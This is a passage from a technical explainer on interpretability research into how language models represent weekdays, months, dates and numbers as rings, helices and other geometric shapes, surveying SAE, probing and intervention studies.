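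The appendix also connects the computational definition with group theory, where irreducibility is a property of an operation rather than a set of points. Moving forward one day turns an ideal circle by 51.4 degrees, and no line through the centre ends up where it started, so the rotation cannot be split into two one-dimensional operations. A ring of four seasons is also irreducible in this sense, because a quarter turn moves every line through the centre, even though the ring is statistically separable. But the argument applies to a model only if the model advances the day by rotating the ring, and Engels and colleagues' scores do not test whether it does.

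### The argument over "linear"

The paper first appeared in May 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The title invited the objection that a ring can still be linear in the sense that its points can add and scale as vectors do. Chris Olah considered this the more important sense of "linear" in his July 2024 note for Anthropic.

Michaud and colleagues write the linear hypothesis in a form that allows for rings:

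x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + …

where each f may be a short list of numbers instead of a single one, and each S holds the directions of the space that the feature occupies. If every f is a single number, this is the usual sum of one-dimensional features. If one of them is a pair of numbers that follows a circle, the features still add up in the same way.

Requiring features to scale limits their possible shapes. As a feature fades, every point on it should move towards zero in a straight line, and only a change of angle should change the meaning. The GPT-2 weekday cone fits this description well. The ring's shape does not imply that doubling the activation for "Monday" would turn it into "Tuesday", or that the vector for Monday depends on which other features are present, either of which would be evidence against linearity.

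Engels and colleagues presented the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations under a narrower title, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The new title addresses the objection to the wording, but the experiments are the same. The paper's discussion leaves open for future work whether models use any representation in a way that *requires* it to be non-linear.

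### One feature or seven?

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that the model has seven features, one per day, whose directions form a ring. Olah thought that any multi-dimensional feature could plausibly be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Each ray from zero through a point on the ring has a fixed meaning, so it behaves like an ordinary feature, and the ring is like an infinite, continuous family of them. For weekdays, the seven rays that correspond to the days are the obvious ones to single out.

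To choose between the descriptions, Olah suggested considering whether some set of rays is the natural one and whether the representation is continuous. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single feature. The evidence on continuity conflicts. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the day towards its neighbour in Mistral 7B, while Gupta and colleagues concluded from Llama 3.1 8B that the days are seven discrete states. Olah was unsure that any of his definitions would last.

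The number of SAE directions doesn't settle whether the ring is irreducibly two-dimensional. The largest GPT-2 SAE had one direction for each of the seven days, but an SAE would also divide a truly continuous circle among several directions, and how many depends on how researchers train it. Bhalla and colleagues tested this in 2026 with five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They define an SAE as capturing a shape if a small, fixed group of directions, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, can rebuild every point on it. Averaged over weekdays, colours and other concepts, the SAEs needed well over that number of directions before the rebuilt shapes stopped improving.

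For the weekdays, individual directions responded selectively to particular days, but the borders between days differed from one SAE to another. One common type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest directions, divided the space into wedges by angle, whereas an older type divided it along straight lines. Bhalla and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles and spheres. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four directions could be active at once, and did worse with fewer or more. Depending on its settings, an SAE can therefore represent the same circle as a compact group of directions or as many overlapping pieces, so the number of directions is little guide to how many features the model has.

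The stability of the directions is better evidence for seven features. If the circle were evenly filled, separately trained SAEs should learn different directions, but GPT-2's direction for a given day is nearly the same across SAEs of different sizes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that such stability is common. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 directions had counterparts in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. The theory also predicts that a large enough SAE will contain both a broad feature and its narrower versions, and the largest GPT-2 SAE did have directions for weekdays in general as well as for single days. However, ordinary text contains only seven names for days, so an SAE would find seven stable clumps whether or not the model can use the positions between them.

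The theory's formal assumptions also make it hard for seven such features to share a flat ring. It requires that no small combination of feature directions cancel out, because otherwise one activation would have two readings. On a perfect circle,

Tuesday + Sunday = 1.247 × Monday

so an activation with both Tuesday and Sunday present would be identical to one with a strong Monday. If each activation may contain four or more features, the condition forces all seven day directions to be linearly independent, and that takes seven dimensions. The days could still form a ring in two of them, provided that each day also had a sizeable component of its own elsewhere. One could reply that a single token rarely means both Tuesday and Sunday, so the ambiguity would seldom matter in practice. But then the days are using the plane in turns, and the theory's proof that its features are unique no longer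 covers them, because it assumes that features occur in every combination.

Describing the ring as seven features also leaves its order unexplained. The Apollo Research post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the order makes the finding interesting, more than the days' similarity or their sharing a small space. If the directions for Tuesday and Friday were swapped in GPT-2's activations, with the same seven features active on the same tokens, the list of features and the texts that activate them would stay the same, but the days would no longer be in calendar order. Grouping the days under a general weekday feature would explain why their directions are close together, but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

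## Why do the names fall in calendar order?

In Wikipedia, "January" occurs near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that such regularities produce the ring. On their account, how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the statistics unchanged. For simple word embeddings, they prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of the embeddings.

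### From word counts to positions

A program such as word2vec learns an embedding for each word purely from which words occur near one another. Karkada and colleagues describe that information as a table with a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j is

similarity = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur together in a short stretch of text, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. The entry is 0 if the pair occurs together as often as chance predicts, 1 if it occurs together three times as often as that, and −2 if it never occurs together.

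Earlier work had shown that word2vec learns embeddings whose inner products approximately match this table. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Inner products determine the shape that a set of points forms, apart from its orientation, so the table determines the shape that the embeddings form.

To find the shape, we need the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the words' coordinates along one principal component. The components are ordered by eigenvalue, largest first.

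### The week as an example

Let C(d) be the similarity of two weekdays that are d days apart, counting the shorter way round. Monday's row of the table, from Monday to Sunday, is then

C(0), C(1), C(2), C(3), C(3), C(2), C(1)

and every other row is the same list shifted along. Number the days a = 0 to 6 and try the list whose entry for day a is cos(2πka/7), where k is the number of full turns that the phase makes in a week. To multiply the list by the row for day a, pair the day d steps ahead with the day d steps behind. They have the same similarity to day a, and their cosines add up to 2 cos(2πka/7) cos(2πkd/7). The total is

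cos(2πka/7) × [C(0) + 2C(1) cos(2πk/7) + 2C(2) cos(4πk/7) + 2C(3) cos(6πk/7)]

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the day a, so the cosine list is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The same steps show that the sine list is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Each k from 1 to 3 therefore gives a cosine and a sine of equal importance, which together place the days on a circle.

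Suppose the similarities are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 at distances 0 to 3. For k = 1 the eigenvalue is

1 + 2(0.6 × 0.623) + 2(0.3 × −0.223) + 2(0.2 × −0.901) = 1.25

| Turns per week (k) | Eigenvalue | Share of variation | Order of the days round the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20, once | none, since PCA subtracts the average | all at one point |
| 1 | 1.25, twice | 66% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
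| 2 | 0.44, twice | 23% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.20, twice | 11% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

The eigenvector for k = 0 is constant and represents what all seven days have in common. The next leading pair of eigenvectors places the seven days in a ring, so a plot of the top two principal components shows them in calendar order.

The calendar order depends on similarity falling with distance. For seven days, any steady fall gives k = 1 the largest eigenvalue. If the similarities at distances 1 to 3 were instead 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, so that days two apart were the most similar, the three eigenvalues would be the same, but the largest would belong to k = 3. PCA would still show a perfect ring, but Monday would be between Wednesday and Saturday.

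### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months rather than weekdays. They used the English Wikipedia of November 2023, which had 2.72 billion words after cleaning, and kept the 25,000 most common words. The month part of the table has nearly the predicted form. As the interval between two months grows, their similarity roughly follows an exponential curve wrapped around the year. Each month's similarity to itself doesn't fit this curve, but that doesn't affect the order of the eigenvalues.

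The embeddings computed from this table place the months in a circle. On its own this is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers calculated the embeddings with the same eigenvector rule that the theory uses, so a table with the symmetry more or less has to produce a circle. Google's Gemma 2 2B is a better test because it is a full language model. Its activations for "The month of the year is January" and the matching prompts for the other eleven months also form a circle, with a similar pattern of inner products.

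May is an exception because the word is also a common verb, which shifts its Wikipedia embedding out of place among the months. The researchers therefore excluded it when they fitted the principal components. In Gemma, "May" on its own stays out of place through all the layers, but in the full prompt the distortion fades from layer to layer. The theory assumes one fixed embedding per word, so it cannot explain this correction.

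The theory probably also explains GPT-2's ring of twentieth-century years. When similarity falls with distance along a line with two ends, the eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer make a whole number of turns, and the first two trace an open loop. Wikipedia's embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow such a curve. It has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that those years break the symmetry.

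The symmetry is only approximate for months too. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured it in a smaller sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. The interval between two months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in their similarity. The leading eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76, whereas exact symmetry would have made the first two equal and the next two equal. Their main result, from October 2026, extends the theory from cycles to any group of symmetries, meaning any set of rearrangements that leaves the statistics unchanged. For example, rotations of a sphere lead to spherical patterns instead of circles. They also applied the theory to musical chords.

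### Removing the months' co-occurrences

If the ring comes from how often months occur together, we might expect removing that information to destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they edited the table instead of the text. They set the probability for every pair of months to its chance value, which turned all 144 month-to-month entries into zeros, and left the months' similarities to other words unchanged.

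In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, again with May excluded from the fit. The inner products between months even came close to the values the researchers had deleted.

Their explanation is that many other words also carry information about the time of year. "Ski" occurs with "December" more than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. In their model, each word i has a peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

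P(i at time t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is a symmetric bump that is highest at zero. Averaged over the year, this makes the similarity of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their peak seasons. The yearly cosine and sine are then eigenvectors of a table that covers all the seasonal words, and their eigenvalue grows with the number of such words. The full table has 625 million entries, so changing 144 of them barely disturbs these eigenvectors. Embeddings with only 1,000 dimensions can't fit every entry separately, so they keep the large patterns and fill in the missing months accordingly.

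A smaller experiment supports this explanation. With the month entries still at zero, a table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words recovered the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the order. The seasonal words were chosen by how closely their embeddings aligned with those of the months, so the experiment shows that such words are sufficient, but not how common they are.

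Karkada and colleagues ran the removal test only on word embeddings. They didn't retrain a language model on altered text or try the test on weekdays, which may have fewer associated words than the seasons do.

### Why a network short of space keeps the ring

Word embeddings have to reproduce co-occurrence, but other networks have different tasks. Prieto and colleagues offer a reason why these networks might form rings as well. The networks that they trained to compress records of which words occur in a passage had to fit 10,000 words into far fewer dimensions, 1,000 in one case, and then recover the words. The network's estimate of whether word i was present is

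ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + the sum over other words j of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, w is a word's direction, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum in the middle is the interference from other words. Interference can help when the words are correlated, although researchers had usually treated it as noise that the network must suppress. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually correct. When a passage lists all twelve months, the contributions from opposite sides of the ring almost cancel, so they don't falsely suggest "Christmas".

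The circle was already in the data. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the raw records, before training any network, the months formed a circle. They also found a circle for weekdays in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, both in the records and in the trained network's weights.

Whether the network keeps the ring depends on how many dimensions it has. In an artificial version with twelve features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a ring. Those with six to ten dimensions put them in opposite pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. The months in the Wikipedia experiment also became closer to perpendicular as the number of dimensions grew. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements in which the features' directions overlap.

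The two theories therefore predict different results for a model with unlimited dimensions. Karkada and colleagues' embeddings would keep the ring because they have to match a table in which neighbouring months are similar, whereas Prieto and colleagues' networks would lose it because they only have to recover the words. A language model probably has far more features than dimensions, so a ring is plausible under both theories.

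### A ring without a calculation

Neither explanation involves calendar arithmetic. PCA shows a ring wherever similarity falls off evenly around a cycle, so a ring is not evidence that a model calculates with it. The Wikipedia embeddings have a month ring, but they are fixed lists of numbers with no layers that could add six months to August. GPT-2 has layers and both rings, yet it fails the calendar tasks.

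Research on numbers gives another reason for caution. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens and examined their embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999. A transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, both had a strong component with period 10. A linear probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings, scoring 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The LSTM's periodic component was stronger, but the probe did no better than chance on its embeddings. Those embeddings varied too much among numbers with the same last digit for the probe to tell the digits apart.

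The periodic component did not require co-occurrence. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the transformer's training text with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequency of each number. The component remained, but the probe's score fell to chance. They leave open whether weekdays and months can also show a periodic pattern without information that a probe can read.

Rings can also form because they help with a task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113 on data in which each pair of numbers appeared only once, so there were no correlations between the numbers. The network still formed circles. It kept 94% accuracy when the researchers left only the directions containing the circles, but accuracy fell to 3% when they removed those directions. A language model's calendar ring could have begun as a by-product of word statistics and then become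 useful to later layers during training.

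## Which other concepts form rings, and are there tori?

If word statistics can produce a ring, concepts other than weekdays and months probably form rings too. Researchers have since tested hours, musical notes, digits, letters and several other lists. Many of these give ring-like results, but the most common test for a ring also gives a positive result for lists that have a beginning and an end.

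### A test on nine lists

*Artificial Unintelligence?* (Desai and Pendharkar, 2026) reports the broadest search, covering nine families of items: weekdays, months, seasons, clock positions, compass bearings, decimal digits, letters of the alphabet, musical-note letters and chess files (the columns of a chessboard, a to h). The search used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each question asked for the item one or two steps before or after a given item in its list.

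The researchers wrote five prompt templates for each family. They used three to choose a layer and fit a circular probe to the target item's place in the cycle, then froze both and scored the probe on the other two. The main score, circular cosine, is 1 if the probe puts every item at exactly the right angle. For comparison, they fitted 100 probes to shuffled labels. A family passed only if its probe beat the 95th percentile of the shuffled fits on both circular cosine and a second score, tangent consistency.

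A family also had to pass an accuracy screen before the researchers examined its geometry. Among other conditions, the model had to answer at least ten percentage points better than chance. In Qwen, seven families passed the screen, and all seven passed the geometry test, with circular cosines from 0.74 to 0.99. Compass bearings and seasons failed the screen, so the researchers did not test whether Qwen has rings for them. In Llama, four families passed the screen, and three of those passed the geometry test.

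The probes worked on templates they were not fitted on, so they probably did not just pick up quirks of wording. But the seven passes in Qwen are not independent findings, because musical notes, chess files and the alphabet all use the same letters as names, and clock positions and digits are both numbers.

### A circular probe can close an open curve

It is puzzling that the alphabet passed, because A doesn't follow Z in ordinary use. When Wurgaft and colleagues fitted curves to Llama's activations, they treated letters as a sequence with two ends and used closed curves only for weekdays and months. Desai and Pendharkar's prompts, by contrast, stated the order of each cycle and included worked examples, so the model could have treated the alphabet as a loop because of the prompts, even if it wouldn't in ordinary text.

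The probe can also fit a ring to items that aren't arranged in one, because a linear map can stretch and flatten the original arrangement. The following scores are least-squares calculations for eight items without noise, not results from the paper.

| True arrangement of the eight items | Circular cosine of the best probe |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced around a circle | 1.00 |
| Evenly spaced along a half-circle, with the ends apart | 0.97 |
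| Evenly spaced along a straight line | 0.65 |
| Eight perpendicular directions, in no order | 1.00 |

A half-circle scores almost as well as a full one, even though its first and last items are as far apart as possible. Perpendicular directions score perfectly because a linear map can send each of them anywhere. Shuffling the labels would detect this only if the shuffle swapped whole items, so that every "Monday" prompt carried Thursday's label, because perpendicular directions would then fit the wrong order as well as the right one. If the shuffle reassigned labels prompt by prompt, perpendicular directions would still pass the test. Desai and Pendharkar do not specify which shuffle they used. Either way, a high circular cosine shows that a linear map can recover the items' positions, but it is weak evidence that the list wraps around from the last item to the first.

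GPT-2 probably represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve that bends round without closing, although they look circular in the plot that Engels and colleagues published. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) measured each year's distance from 1900 along the curve, moving only between neighbouring points. Ranking the years by this distance put them in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. On a closed ring, 1999 would be next to 1900, so the distance would rise until about mid-century and then fall.

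### Dates, times and seasons

A fairer test compares the circle with other shapes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2026) does this for several kinds of time expression in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A typical prompt lists three people's birthdays, and the task is to name the oldest. The prompt's label is the correct person's birthday, rescaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.

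Each candidate shape predicts a distance between any two labels. If δ is the difference between them, the predictions are

- line: δ
- half-circle: 2 sin(πδ/2)
- circle: 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ)

For 1 January and 31 December, δ is 1, so the line predicts a distance of 1, the half-circle 2 and the circle 0. The method finds the linear projection W into three dimensions that best reproduces the predicted distances, and then measures the remaining error on prompts that it did not use for fitting:

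S = the sum of (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / the sum of dᵢⱼ²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two activations, dᵢⱼ is the predicted distance between them, and the sums run over all pairs. The shape with the lowest S fits best.

| Time expression | Best-fitting shape | Models, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the year | circle | 7 |
| Time of day, to the minute | circle | 7 |
| Day of the year, when the question is about seasons | separate clusters | 8 |
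| Time of day, when the question is about parts of the day | separate clusters | 8 |
| Year of a historical event, 1900 to 2000 | half-circle | 6 |
| How often something happens | line with logarithmic spacing | 8 |
| How long something lasts | line with logarithmic spacing | 8 |

For days of the year and times of day, a closed ring fit better than the open shapes here, which is better evidence of a ring than a circular probe alone can give. The result for years also agrees with the bent timeline in GPT-2, even though the model had to supply the date in these prompts from clues such as the day Pius X became Pope.

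But the circle's lead is often small. The 2025 version of the paper reports scores for every shape in Llama 3.1 8B as −log S, where higher is better. For dates, the circle scored 2.21 and the half-circle 2.04. For times of day, the scores were 1.25 and 1.08, so both shapes fitted times of day much less well than dates. Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the leading shapes, and they suggest that a model may hold several arrangements of the same concept at once.

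The season result shows that a concept's shape can depend on the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the activations at the date formed a circle. When the prompt went on to ask who was born in summer, the activations at its final token formed separate clusters instead. Clusters suit that question because answering it requires only the season of each birthday, not the order of the seasons. There is no good evidence yet for a ring of seasons, but nobody seems to have tested seasons thoroughly on a question that needs their order.

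A well-fitting circle doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 12% of the time-of-day questions correctly, although the circle was its best-fitting shape.

### Musical notes and chords

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied musical notes alongside hours, weekdays and months. In the month version, a conference runs from one month to another, such as January to March, and the model must complete an interval of the same length starting in a third month, such as May. To isolate the part of the final token's activation that depends jointly on the first two months, the researchers averaged over the third month and subtracted what each of the first two contributes separately.

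In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that part mostly depends on the difference between the two months, counted around the year. January to March and November to January are both steps of two months, so they give similar activations. These intervals would be very different in a list with two ends, so this is some evidence that the model represents the months as a cycle. The researchers reproduced the pattern for notes, hours and weekdays, and in six other models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. However, the pattern concerns intervals rather than single notes, and their control experiments suggest that it can arise simply because the words occur together.

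The clearest musical ring comes from chords, but not from a model of ordinary language. Storan and colleagues computed embeddings for the 24 major and minor chords from 371 chorales by Bach. The twelve major chords form a ring, and the twelve minor chords form another in the same plane, in between them. Both rings follow the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. Number the major chords m = 0 to 11 by semitone from C, and give each one the phase

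phase(m) = 150° × m

C is then at 0° and C sharp at 150°, on the far side of the ring. G, seven semitones above C, is at 7 × 150° = 1,050°, which is the same as 330°, only 30° from C. A regular ring can therefore put adjacent notes of the scale far apart if pieces of music seldom use their chords together.

The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98 per chord. They also matched, with a cosine of 0.91, the activations of ChordBERT, a 4.71-million-parameter transformer that processes chord sequences. These results support the theory that co-occurrence shapes the ring, but they don't show that Llama or GPT-2 has a ring of chords.

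### What makes a torus

A torus combines two circles whose phases can vary separately. If the phases are θ and φ, each point on it is

torus(θ, φ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ)

The first two coordinates trace one circle and the last two trace the other in a separate plane, so the shape occupies four dimensions. Fitting it into three dimensions gives the familiar doughnut but stretches the outer edge. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) found the four-dimensional version in a network trained to remember two orientations, with each stored in its own plane. That network did not process language, but the evidence for a torus in a language model should look similar, with a change in one angle moving the activation around one circle without changing its position on the other.

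Two circles do not form a torus if a single value determines the position on both. In Storan and colleagues' word embeddings, the months lie on a circle of period 12 and also on a fainter one of period 6, with typical steps of 31 and 66 degrees per month. Each month has a fixed position on both circles, so the twelve months trace a single closed loop. The second circle only bends this loop, roughly into the shape of the rim of a saddle-shaped crisp.

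### Numbers on several circles

The best-supported torus-like structure in language models concerns numbers. Numbers do not repeat, but their last digits do, and a model can hold a number as its phases at several periods. The phase of the number a at period T is

phase = 360° × (a mod T) / T

where a mod T is the remainder when a is divided by T. The cosine and sine of this angle make up a Fourier feature. For 14, the remainders at periods 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4, so the phases are 0°, 288° and 144°.

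| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 14.4° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 50.4° |
| 15 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 54.0° |
| 19 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 68.4° |

Period 5 alone cannot distinguish 14 from 19, but period 2 can, because one is even and the other odd. Together, those two periods determine the last digit. For example, 4 is the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. But 4, 14 and 24 have the same phases at both periods. Adding period 100 distinguishes all the numbers from 0 to 99. In principle period 100 could do this alone, but it puts 14 and 15 only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would confuse them, while period 2 puts them 180 degrees apart.

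The phases at periods 2 and 5 are independent, since even and odd numbers can each leave any remainder when divided by 5. Together they form a torus only in a limited sense, because period 2 has just two positions rather than a full circle. Period 10 adds no information, since periods 2 and 5 already determine the last digit, but it may make that digit easier for later layers to use.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong components with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL. A component with period 2.5 repeats twice every five numbers. They also trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, where it reached 99.7% accuracy. They then filtered periods out of the outputs of its layers. Accuracy fell to 27% when they removed the short periods, up to about 10, and to 6% when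 they removed the longer ones.

The mistakes show what each group of periods contributes. Without the long periods in the MLP layers, the answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the correct last digit. Without the short periods in the attention layers, the answers were roughly the right size but off by up to 5. The embeddings also matter, since GPT-2 small reached only 54% on the task when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with the pre-trained number embeddings and kept them fixed.

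### The number helix

Circles alone would make 0 and 100 identical at all these periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, therefore added a straight direction that grows with the number. They modelled the activation at a number a as

C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket holds the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods, which makes nine values. The matrix C, fitted to the data, maps these values into activation space. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, where the point goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. With four periods, the point goes round four circles at once. The researchers found this structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B for numbers from 0 to 99, and the directions for different periods were mostly perpendicular.

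To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran an addition problem with the wrong first number and then replaced the activation at that number. Copying in the whole activation from the correct problem raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Copying in only the helix fit raised it by 7.21, and the circles without the line raised it by 6.83. The top nine principal components, a general-purpose summary of the same size, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in *a* raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come just from having nine adjustable components.

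The helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. The principal components did better than the helix on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. Some information needed for those tasks evidently lies outside the fitted circles and line.

### How common are number circles?

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and much older word embeddings. Since a peak doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainders, they also tested linear probes on the embeddings of eight pre-trained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. At periods 2, 5 and 10, the probes scored above 98 for every model, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes can also read the remainders of longer numbers that span several tokens. For numbers up to 999,999,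 a probe at the last token in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B scored 99.1 at period 10.

Period 7, which would suit weekdays, is much rarer. Only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with 84.4, and the other seven models scored near or below chance. A model can therefore have a ring of weekdays without a matching circle for ordinary numbers. This matters for questions such as "five days from Monday", where the offset is a number. Feucht and colleagues found number circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which they later traced calendar questions to base-10 addition.

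The base in which people write numbers probably explains the preferred periods. Fu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. In base 10, a probe could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly; in base 15, it could read those for 3, 5 and 15. Both bases are products of two numbers with no common factor, so each digit splits into two independent remainders. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and does not split this way, and in base 16 the probes did no better than chance.

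These probes show that a model's embeddings separate the remainders, but not that the remainders lie in order around a circle. Fu and colleagues tested for the circular arrangement directly in models trained only on addition. With nine-digit sums, a two-dimensional circular probe identified the last digit from its angle 84% of the time. With three-digit sums, its accuracy was 11%, close to chance.

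### No calendar torus so far

Weekday and hour are natural candidates for a torus, because any hour can occur on any day. A model could represent the day on one circle and the hour on another, giving 7 × 24 = 168 combinations. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have shown a torus for this or any other pair of calendar concepts.

Gupta and colleagues came closest to finding a torus, using sentences that named both an hour and a day. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the hours varied mainly along a single direction, nearly perpendicular to the weekday ring. The researchers did not show that the hours curve back from late evening to early morning. If they don't, the combined shape is closer to a cylinder than to a torus.

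Their result does not rule out a torus under other conditions. They read the activation at the weekday, in sentences that only stated a time and a day. Tiblias and colleagues instead used questions that required the model to compare times, and the circle fitted best on those. A convincing test would have to find both rings in the same activations and show that changing the hour does not change the day's phase.

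Tiblias and colleagues examined one pair of time concepts together, the starting date of a workshop and its length. They recovered a flat sheet with the date along one axis and the length along the other, but their method could not fit any other two-dimensional shape to a pair of labels. Since durations don't repeat, one could expect at most a cylinder from this pair, not a torus.

Language models can arrange concepts on other curved surfaces. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) found that Mistral Large 2 arranges stars and constellations on a sphere according to their positions in the night sky. The paper describes the curved structures previously found in language models, such as the rings of months, as one-dimensional. This fits with the absence of any reported calendar torus.

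Arora and colleagues' interval questions may be a good place to look for a torus. Their prompts vary two months independently, and their decomposition separates each month's contribution to the final token's activation. If the two contributions traced rings in different planes, their sum would form a torus. Arora and colleagues focused instead on the part of the activation that depends on both months jointly.

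## Does moving a model around the ring change its answer?

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the position on the ring changes the answer to a calendar question. Engels and colleagues showed this by overwriting each model's internal representation of the starting weekday or month and checking whether the answer changed to match. They summarized the result on their conference slides as "Yes, the circle is causal!" This is fair if "causal" refers to how the model identifies the starting day or month, not to how it does the arithmetic.

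### The weekday and month tasks

The questions are the same 49 about weekdays and 144 about months in which the rings appeared at the starting weekday or month. A weekday prompt begins "Let's do some day of the week math" and ends with an unfinished statement such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers took the highest-scoring weekday or month name as the model's answer and ignored all other words.

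| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing at random | 7 | 12 |

The interventions cover only the two larger models. GPT-2 does no better than guessing, so editing its ring could reveal little about how it computes the answer.

Those two models make different kinds of mistake. In the item-by-item results, 13 of Mistral's 18 weekday errors and 17 of its 19 month errors are exactly one step too early, as if it had counted the start item as the first step. It also missed all seven questions with an offset of seven days, where the answer is the start day. Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, even when the correct day was Sunday, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a counting error. Its only month error was answering January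 instead of February for nine months after May. Mistral's one-step errors could come from a small slip around the ring, but also from counting along an ordinary number line.

Both models fail when the same sums appear in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡". Feucht and colleagues found the same failure in Llama 3.1 8B for sums modulo 7, 12 and 24. The models' success with calendars therefore doesn't seem to come from a general ability to do modular arithmetic on request, although the failures may only reflect unfamiliar notation.

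### Writing a different day into the activation

The edit takes place at the token for the start item, such as "Monday", and at one layer at a time. It has four steps:

1. Collect the activations at the start item from all the prompts in the task, and reduce each one to its top five principal components.
2. Fit a circular probe that turns those five numbers into the start item's point on the unit circle.
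3. Choose a different start item and calculate its point on the circle.
4. Replace the activation with one that has the new point in the plane of the ring and the task's average everywhere else, then let the model finish its run.

Without the reduction to five components, the probe would have 8,192 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any labelling of 49 prompts. With five components, it has ten numbers to place seven days, each with two coordinates.

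Let W be the matrix that reduces an activation to five numbers, and Wᵀ the matrix that turns five numbers back into a full activation. P is the probe, x̄ is the average activation at the start item, and a′ is the number of the new day. The edited activation is

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(a′) − P W x̄)

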